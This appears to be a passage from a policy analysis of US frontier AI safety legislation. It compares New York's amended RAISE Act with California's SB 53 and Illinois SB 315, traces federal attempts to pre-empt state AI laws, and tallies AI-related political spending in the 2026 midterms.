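| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
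| Largest penalty | 5% of compute cost, then 15% | $10M, then $30M | $1M, then $3M |
| Who oversees it | Attorney general | Attorney general | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with lawsuits left to the attorney general |

The revenue test, the framework and the end of the release ban bring the law closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

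The change in coverage helps start-ups most. A start-up that had spent $300 million on training but had little revenue would have had to follow all the rules in the June bill. Under the amended law, it has only lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about new models and reporting incidents, and the civil penalties do not apply to it. The June bill would have left out a company with large revenue that trains a powerful model cheaply, but the amended law covers it.

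New York also adopted California's four kinds of reportable incident, almost word for word. The June text was broader and could have covered a model acting without a user's request, if the event was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack, which California officials placed below SB 53's threshold, would probably fall below New York's too. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but it applies only to incidents that meet the threshold.

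Some of the changes made the law stricter. They lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, which the June bill did not require.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes other provisions as a "marked departure" from California's law. For example, New York's new office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, while in California a state department can only advise the legislature on changes to the thresholds. But the RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53.

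Hochul asked for the amendments, and industry welcomed them. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in New York, thanked her on the day she signed the bill and said matching California's law would reduce the "patchwork" of state rules. Its statement fits Ha's account of the lobbying but does not show which changes the companies had requested.

### Who did the work in New York

The campaign for the RAISE Act probably needed few people. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors, both work on state legislation, so the same staff could have followed bills in Albany and Sacramento. Even a separate team as large as the 13 people estimated for SB 53 would have cost only about $2 million a year, at the Center for AI Policy's cost per employee. (This only gives an idea of scale, because it does not use either side's reported lobbying costs.)

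Carrying out the law will cost far more than that. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million for the RAISE Act, to pay for computer systems and a compliance team. If half goes to staff at $160,000 each, it would pay about 32 people for a year, nearly as many as the EU AI Office has in its safety unit. Large developers must share the office's running costs, so the money should not come out of philanthropic research grants.

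The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company, so his appointment took nobody away from technical research.

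New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Much of this work would count as technical in a headcount. Even spread over ten years, the $55 million would provide $5.5 million a year, more than twice the estimated cost of a 13-person campaign.

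### How Illinois passed its law

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill making technical changes to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. In May 2026 senators replaced the whole text with rules for frontier AI developers. The Senate passed the new version 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0 less than a week later, according to Anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* (2026), which cites NBC News. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July.

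Illinois's law applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like SB 53, it requires companies to disclose their safety practices and protects whistleblowers. It has the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports as New York's law and the same maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million, which only the attorney general can seek.

From January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York law has an equivalent, though SB 1047 and the first draft of the RAISE Act would both have required annual audits.

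The auditors will check whether a company does what it has promised, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* (2026). A company with weak promises could pass easily. Even so, the audits go further than SB 53, which has no systematic check of this kind.

The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. State representative Daniel Didech, who spoke at the signing, compared it to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel. Trade groups objected that the bill could create legal liability and harm open-source developers, and raised concerns about standards. The near-unanimous votes suggest that these objections persuaded few legislators.

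The Hugging Face attack can't explain the support for the bill, because it happened a few days after Pritzker signed.

### Did copying make the later laws cheaper?

Illinois legislators copied from earlier laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled "in significant part" on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an "affiliate" in the same words as New York's amended law. That definition is fairly standard legal language and would prove little by itself, but the penalties and deadlines also match, which makes coincidence unlikely.

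The savings depend on how much of a campaign's cost goes to writing the bill. Suppose writing it costs D and persuading one legislature to pass it costs C. Passing separately written bills in n states costs n(D + C). Sharing one text reduces the cost to D + nC, saving (n − 1)D.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent 20% of its 2024 budget on lawyers. If all of that went to drafting and the rest to persuasion, reusing the first law's text for two more would cut the total cost of the three by only 13%. This figure is very rough, since the fund's lawyers surely did more than draft, but it suggests that copying alone saves little. Later laws become much cheaper only if legislators and governors also become easier to persuade.

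Illinois's SB 315 won 91% of the vote in the state Senate and every vote cast in the House, while California's SB 53 won 78% of the final vote in that state's Senate. The Illinois General Assembly finished with SB 315 on 29 May, only eight days after the Senate vote, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

New York is the best counterexample. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act quickly, but the sponsors then waited six months for a signature and another three for the final text. That text dropped the release ban and cut the maximum penalty by nine tenths. The bill's similarity to California's SB 1047 may even have made the sponsors' work harder, because opponents had already fought that bill.

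Companies may also have stopped resisting because another similar law costs them little. Once a developer has written a framework for California, it can publish nearly the same document for New York and Illinois. This would explain, without giving advocacy groups much credit, why the later laws were easier to pass. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, whose audits were a new expense.

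Shared wording does not prove that the same few groups spread the text from state to state. In New York, the governor insisted on California's wording, and the local industry group welcomed it. In Illinois, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a separate bill in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which used the terms "critical harms" and "safety and security protocol" for nearly the opposite purpose. It would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a protocol and a transparency report.

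Illinois legislators also did some drafting of their own. Didech had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined rules for frontier models with child-safety plans for large chatbot providers and already included outside audits. Local legislators and their staff probably also did much of the work of adapting the text, choosing between the competing bills and finding the votes.

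The number of laws still grew much faster than the policy workforce. Governors signed no frontier safety laws in 2024, then three in the ten months from September 2025. New organisations added at most 28% to the non-technical staff in McAleese's census during 2024 and 2025. Three laws are too few to calculate a growth rate, but they show that several laws can pass without a matching rise in staff.

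Counting laws also makes progress look faster than it was. All three laws apply to largely the same companies, and the second and third repeat most of the first. New York mainly added a faster reporting deadline, registration and an office that can write rules, and Illinois added the audits. Some would call this a success, because the three laws together form what Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

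### Registration in New York

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The RAISE Act and most of the Illinois rules also take effect on 1 January.

The amended law, as published by the New York State Senate, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of DIGIT's costs. Private companies must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the business. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest of these developers. Bad publicity will probably be a stronger reason to file than the fine.

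On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York will therefore have two new teams working on the same few companies, in addition to the evaluators at Binghamton.

Hochul has said the state could also look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". DIGIT must publish annual reports on frontier AI safety from 2028 and can use them to recommend changes to the law.

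## The fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and Congress could override all three with a single clause. Since May 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to stop state regulation of AI through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and a proposed national framework. By early December 2026 none of these had produced a federal statute that did so.

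AI safety groups helped to defend the states' power to regulate, but governors, state legislators, unions and children's groups did much of the work.

### How federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also include a clause naming the kinds of state law it wants to block, called express pre-emption. Even without such a clause, courts sometimes decide that federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that they leave no room for state rules. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) gives nuclear power as an example. Courts held that the Atomic Energy Act blocked state laws on building and operating nuclear plants, but many other state laws on the plants remained in force.

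A president can't cancel state laws alone. He can send government lawyers to challenge them in court, attach conditions to some federal grants, or ask agencies to use powers Congress has already given them. *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), an article by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it "far from certain" that this approach will work.

The three state frontier laws are so similar that a single federal clause would override them all, along with any copies in other states. All three cover safety disclosures and incident reports, and Illinois adds audits. One win in Congress would therefore let opponents undo laws that supporters have to pass state by state. Losing the state laws would matter much less, though, if Congress replaced them with equally strong federal rules.

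### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

On 13 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. States could still have passed such laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, but few would have bothered if they couldn't enforce them.

On 22 May, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass the budget bill containing the moratorium. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* quotes the wording, which covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems but exempted criminal penalties and laws that applied to AI in the same way as to everything else. A state could therefore have used an ordinary fraud law against an AI company, but could not have made the company publish a safety plan. New York's legislature passed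 the RAISE Act while the Senate was considering the moratorium, and California's legislature was still considering SB 53.

The moratorium offered no federal rules in return, which Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calls unprecedented. Bullock compares it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which also blocked state rules without replacing them. But that law covered only airlines' rates, routes and services, and states could still license pilots and decide where to put airports.

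Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But under the Senate's Byrd Rule, everything in such a bill must concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the new money at $500 million. Opponents warned that states could lose their share of the whole $42 billion programme. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the condition backfired.

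Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Amazon, Google and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also supported it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic, briefly agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have cut it to five years and exempted some state laws. Advocates argued that Tennessee could still lose its protections for children and artists, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed removing the moratorium, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

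The vote overstates opposition to the moratorium, since even Cruz voted to remove it. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, which supported the moratorium, describes the vote as an agreement to drop the subject so the larger bill could pass. The blogger thezvi, who opposed the moratorium, accepts a similar explanation in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. He adds that the one dissenter, Thom Tillis, was voting against every amendment on principle.

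The moratorium's survival depended on a few Republicans. The party held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republican votes would be enough. The margin in the House was even narrower. The bill had passed there by a single vote in May, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had since said she would vote against the whole bill if the moratorium stayed in it.

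### How much credit AI safety groups can claim

A broad coalition opposed the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Axios also reports opposition from labour unions, religious organisations, conservative commentators and more than 100 groups concerned with consumers and children. The Consumer Federation of America says in its *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) that its members called their senators.

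Among AI safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington lobbying group, has the clearest claim to have helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, says the group helped to organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, helped to collect over 25,000 petitions, and arranged a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. This is the group's own account, and "helped to organise" could mean anything from running the coalition to circulating a letter.

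Most of the arguments against pre-emption reflected concerns from outside the AI safety movement. The group's president, Brad Carson, attributed the defeat partly to the number of popular laws at risk, including protections for children, artists and consumers. thezvi thought the decisive opposition came from Republicans who distrusted large technology companies, and that it had "essentially nothing to do" with the dangers that worried him most. He presumed that fear of catastrophe had mattered in the background, but almost nobody mentioned it in public.

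AI safety groups therefore deserve credit for part of the organising but little of the winning argument. They probably also had less influence on the decisive Republicans than conservative activists did. According to a claim that thezvi relays, Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme played a key role in persuading Blackburn to abandon the compromise.

thezvi warned that this kind of alliance would be less useful for passing a law. Opponents of a bad bill can all have different reasons, but he thought supporters of a good one should explain what they really want from it. One LessWrong reader drew nearly the opposite lesson, that safety advocates should add other people's popular causes to their bills and build a giant coalition.

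The campaign probably took very little of the AI safety field's staff time and money. If ten people at Americans for Responsible Innovation had worked on nothing else for the seven weeks between the committee vote and the Senate vote, they would have done about 1.3 person-years of work. That would cost roughly $215,000 at the Center for AI Policy's cost per employee. If each of the 130 advocacy groups had lent one person for a week, they would have added 2.5 person-years, mostly from outside the field.

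Federal lobbying reports can't settle the cost for either side, because, like California's, they don't show how much an organisation spent on each subject.

Most of the coalition's members already worked for states, unions or charities, so their work should not count as growth in AI safety. The petitions, letters and press conferences also did not require technical researchers to leave their jobs.

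### The defence bill of autumn 2025

Republican leaders tried again that November through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a study by the think tank Center for American Progress, dates the first reports of this attempt to 17 November. Two days later, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that lawmakers were circulating language against enforcing state AI laws.

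Nobody had published the text when Bullock wrote about it later that week. He thought the late timing suggested the text would resemble the failed moratorium, and he expected the attempt to fail.

Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Greene were among the Republicans who objected. *Technology states fight Trump's AI push* (2025) quotes a letter whose writers reminded Congress that it had gone years without passing comprehensive rules on privacy or the harms of social media. They feared that states would lose their existing protections while waiting for Congress to act on AI.

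The administration's efforts against state AI laws did not produce a federal ban, and in February 2026 *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) described them as "so far unsuccessful". By then the dispute had led both sides to form political committees for the midterm elections.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text, which told several parts of the government to act:

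- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make those states ineligible for some broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
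- Two presidential advisers had to draft a national law for Congress. It could not override state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI.

The order's main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, but it also directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that might violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure rules, so a legal challenge to them could begin with that argument.

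Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that the Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline. By late June the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor the notice about broadband money, and the FCC could not start until it had the list. The FTC did not ask for comments on a proposed statement until 1 July, more than three months late.

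In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the Colorado law, and the Justice Department joined the case. Jung counts the case as the task force's first win, saying that the state agreed to pause enforcement and the court then blocked the law. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says that Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled. Both accounts could be right if the court only put the agreed pause into effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the weaker replacement on 14 May, so the administration got much of what it wanted without a ruling it could use against other states.

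The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed each of these steps. Its director, Alan Butler, argued that the president has no power to eliminate state laws, and EPIC told the FTC that the agency could not override them either. EPIC, which Butler joined in 2011, is another established organisation that has taken on AI.

The administration may have had more effect with a letter to Utah. HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have required child protection plans for large chatbots. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate.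 Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary and plans to reintroduce his proposal.

### The bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law to replace state rules it considered burdensome. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the request did not change the law. Members of Congress had several proposals of their own, which differed mainly in how many state laws they would override.

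| Proposal in Congress | Main sponsors | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, draft of March | Blackburn (Republican) | Those that conflict with the bill |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Young (Republican), Cantwell (Democrat) | None expressly |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Those specifically about developing AI models, for three years |
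| FRONTIER Act, July | Obernolte, Trahan | New duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, outline of November | Trahan | Only those less protective than the federal rules |

Jung argued that the Future of AI Innovation Act could still displace state laws, because federal agencies would occupy the whole field. This seems unlikely, because the bill would have a federal centre develop voluntary practices, whereas the nuclear rules Bullock describes were compulsory and very detailed.

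The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists industry, civil society and labour groups among the critics of the Great American AI Act. One safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A House commission on AI, whose co-chair opposed any pre-emption, rejected the draft as a basis for talks. Anthropic wanted courts to read pre-emption narrowly and resolve doubtful cases in favour of the states.

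On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against a much wider range of state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, was narrower. It had three sponsors from each party and applied only to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would have left states free to regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no progress after the bill went to committee that day.

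The bill threatened the state safety laws more directly than its narrow scope suggests, because it covered the same few companies and the same subjects. The word "new" is also ambiguous. A court might read it as sparing state laws already in force, or as pre-empting any state duty beyond the federal ones.

### National rules and a voluntary accord

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. It had preferred federal rules during the fight over SB 1047 too, but had since supported the Illinois law.

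On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press and other news reports, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't override any state law, so companies that signed it still have to file their reports in California and New York.

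### The midterms and a federal "floor"

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's limit on state laws into a floor. States could keep stricter rules, but federal law would replace weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was also adding audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

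A federal floor would make the state laws a starting point for national rules instead of a target for pre-emption, but its effect would depend on who decides which law is stricter. New York's law gives companies less time to report incidents than California's SB 53 does, but it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. A judge who compared each state law as a whole with the federal one could reach a different answer from a judge who compared them rule by rule.

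Passing the bill will also be difficult. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Trump could then veto the bill.

Representatives from both parties have launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation that has more than two dozen members. Its members already hold office, so the caucus increases political interest in AI safety without necessarily adding to the field's staff.

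### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a national standard argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a panel on 1 December that small businesses would suffer most. He gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages but limit the personal information they may collect to do so (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

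His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About 94% of that is extra tax revenue, which the association's economist expects if companies adopt AI faster. The estimate depends almost entirely on the economist's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

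The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many dealt with subjects such as deepfakes or chatbots for children, and very few with catastrophic risk.

The cost argument is weaker when applied to the state frontier safety laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to large developers, which can afford to write a few similar reports. These laws require almost nothing of small businesses that only use AI models.

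There is a better argument for national rules on catastrophic risk. A company trains one model and sells it across the country, so one state's law can affect everyone. An engineered pandemic would also cross state borders. Bullock, who opposed the moratorium, thinks the federal government would ideally do most of the regulation of frontier AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) also accepted that federal pre-emption could in principle give companies clearer and more consistent rules. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to handle national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, and Fiefia takes a similar view.

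The main disagreement is about what Congress should offer in exchange for blocking state laws, and when. Supporters of the moratorium mostly promised federal rules later. Bullock replied that if Congress blocked state laws first, it would have less reason to write its own rules, and nobody could learn from the states' mistakes.

Bullock draws his evidence mainly from history. Cities regulated electricity first, states began taking over in 1907, and Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935 after courts struck down state rules on interstate sales. Nobody in the 1880s could have predicted the right division of powers. Bullock says the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reached similar conclusions in its study of earlier technologies.

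The electricity example is also weakened by the half-century or so it took to reach a national law. There may not be that much time with AI, and bad early rules can be hard to undo. Bullock proposes overriding only the kinds of state law that Congress has replaced, and for no more than about two years at a time. Dean Ball had proposed three years, in exchange for a federal transparency law slightly stronger than the existing state ones. Fiefia told the December panel that even three years was "a lifetime in AI".

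## Election spending in the 2026 midterms

The fight over pre-emption moved into the midterm elections, where two networks of political committees spent about $117 million. Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, said it spent more than $63 million. That is about 26 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in 2024, the year of SB 1047. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state laws, spent at least $54 million, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit.

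### How the two networks are built

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a group of cryptocurrency super PACs that spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races, helping friendly candidates in both parties and attacking critics. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that the two groups share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and two of their largest donors, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

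The main committee raises money and passes it to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

A non-profit, Public First Action, sits at the top of Public First. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded it as a 501(c)(4) in November 2025. Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, already worked in AI policy, and he called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for starting the group. Public First Action has ties to three super PACs: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Public First PAC for both.

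Each kind of organisation, and each individual donor, faces different rules.

| Source of money | What it may do in federal elections | Limit on donations | Donors named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Advertise for or against candidates, without coordinating with them | None | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) | Some election work, as long as this is not its main activity | None | No |
| Company PAC funded by employees | Give directly to candidates | $5,000 per person a year | Above $200 |
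| Individual | Give directly to candidates | $3,500 per election | Above $200 |

Tax lawyers usually interpret the rule for 501(c)(4) organizations as requiring election work to stay below half of their spending. Issue advertising can closely resemble campaigning without counting toward that limit. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* describes a Public First Action advertisement that praised Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and asked viewers to phone him in support of AI safeguards. The advertisement may not have counted as election work because it did not tell viewers how to vote.

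### Anthropic's $40 million

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. The company wanted transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on chips, and no pre-emption of state laws without stronger federal safeguards. The announcement did not mention any limit on using the money in elections, and Reuters (2026) reported that the money would support candidates who favoured regulation.

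In April an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred Public First from using its gift to influence federal elections, according to the newsletter Transformer. Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First, because politicians and other donors believed it had a rich company's money to spend on campaigns.

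Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, and this time said publicly that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's money could still help the election campaign despite the restriction. If Public First Action spent the $40 million on public education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and keep its election work below half of its spending. Without Anthropic's money, it would have had to use some of those donors' money for education. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one example of its work outside elections, a project to win conservative support for AI safeguards.

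Anthropic also gave $900,000 to California Democratic committees and an independent turnout group days before the vote, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026). The state party, which received $525,000, said the contributions would help it elect Democrats. The restriction on the Public First gifts did not cover this money.

### Who paid for the advertisements

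Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. By then, Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Other donors must therefore have provided more than $60 million.

The June total plus the July gift comes to at least $100 million, of which Anthropic gave at most 40%. At the end of September Scripps News reported a total of $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, but that figure was probably out of date.

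Very few of the other donors are publicly known. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money in May to one of the super PACs, which could spend it on campaigns for or against candidates (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*). News outlets disagree about how much Anthropic staff gave to Public First. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), a machine-run comparison of their coverage, found totals of $1.26 million and $2.2 million. Even if the larger figure excludes Amodei's gift, these donations add up to about $3 million, or 5% of the $63 million.

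Super PACs must disclose their donors, but when Public First Action gives money to one, the filing lists only Public First Action, so its own donors can stay anonymous.

Leading the Future's main committee had taken in $75.98 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave another $25 million. If all $75 million went to the main committee, these donors provided nearly everything it raised.

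The committee bought no election advertisements. It passed $47 million to other committees, so adding its payments to its affiliates' advertising costs would count that money twice.

Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. Routing the money this way makes some of the network's spending harder to follow, and a campaign finance watchdog says it broke disclosure rules.

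Federal filings published on 3 December cover 15 October to 23 November. Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026) reports that they revealed many late moves by outside groups across the election, but not all the donors behind them. The networks' totals of $63 million and $54 million date from the week of the election, before those filings were published.

### Donations from laboratory staff

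Employees of AI companies also gave directly to candidates. By the end of March, Anthropic staff had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 and OpenAI staff had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The Anthropic donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, so there were at most about 70, and three people gave almost a third of the total.

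About a third of the Anthropic money went to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, the sponsors of the New York and California laws. Bores received $186,000 and Wiener more than $110,000. Staff of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours also gave to them.

These sums are small compared with the super PACs' budgets, but a campaign can spend a direct donation on whatever it needs most, including staff and rallies, while a super PAC must guess what would help. Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, an employee-funded committee that can give to candidates (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)), but it had raised only $119,019 by late May.

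### The results

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63M, by its own count | At least $54M |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected, by the first reports | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |
| Spending per candidate | $3.7M | $1.1M |

Two of Leading the Future's races, including a close Senate race in Mississippi, were undecided when these figures were published, so its final number of wins could be as high as 43. Spending per candidate is each group's total divided by its number of candidates, which is slightly too high for both groups because the totals include more than congressional advertising. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

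Spending on state races accounts for part of the $38 million gap. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Non-profit advertising and transfers to other committees may account for more of it.

The win rates are weak evidence of which network was more persuasive, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

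Party affected the November results far more than money did. Democrats gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate. Elon Musk gave $486 million, mostly to help Republicans, but only two of the 40 candidates he supported with at least $100,000 won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*. Most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, while the Democrats it backed did better.

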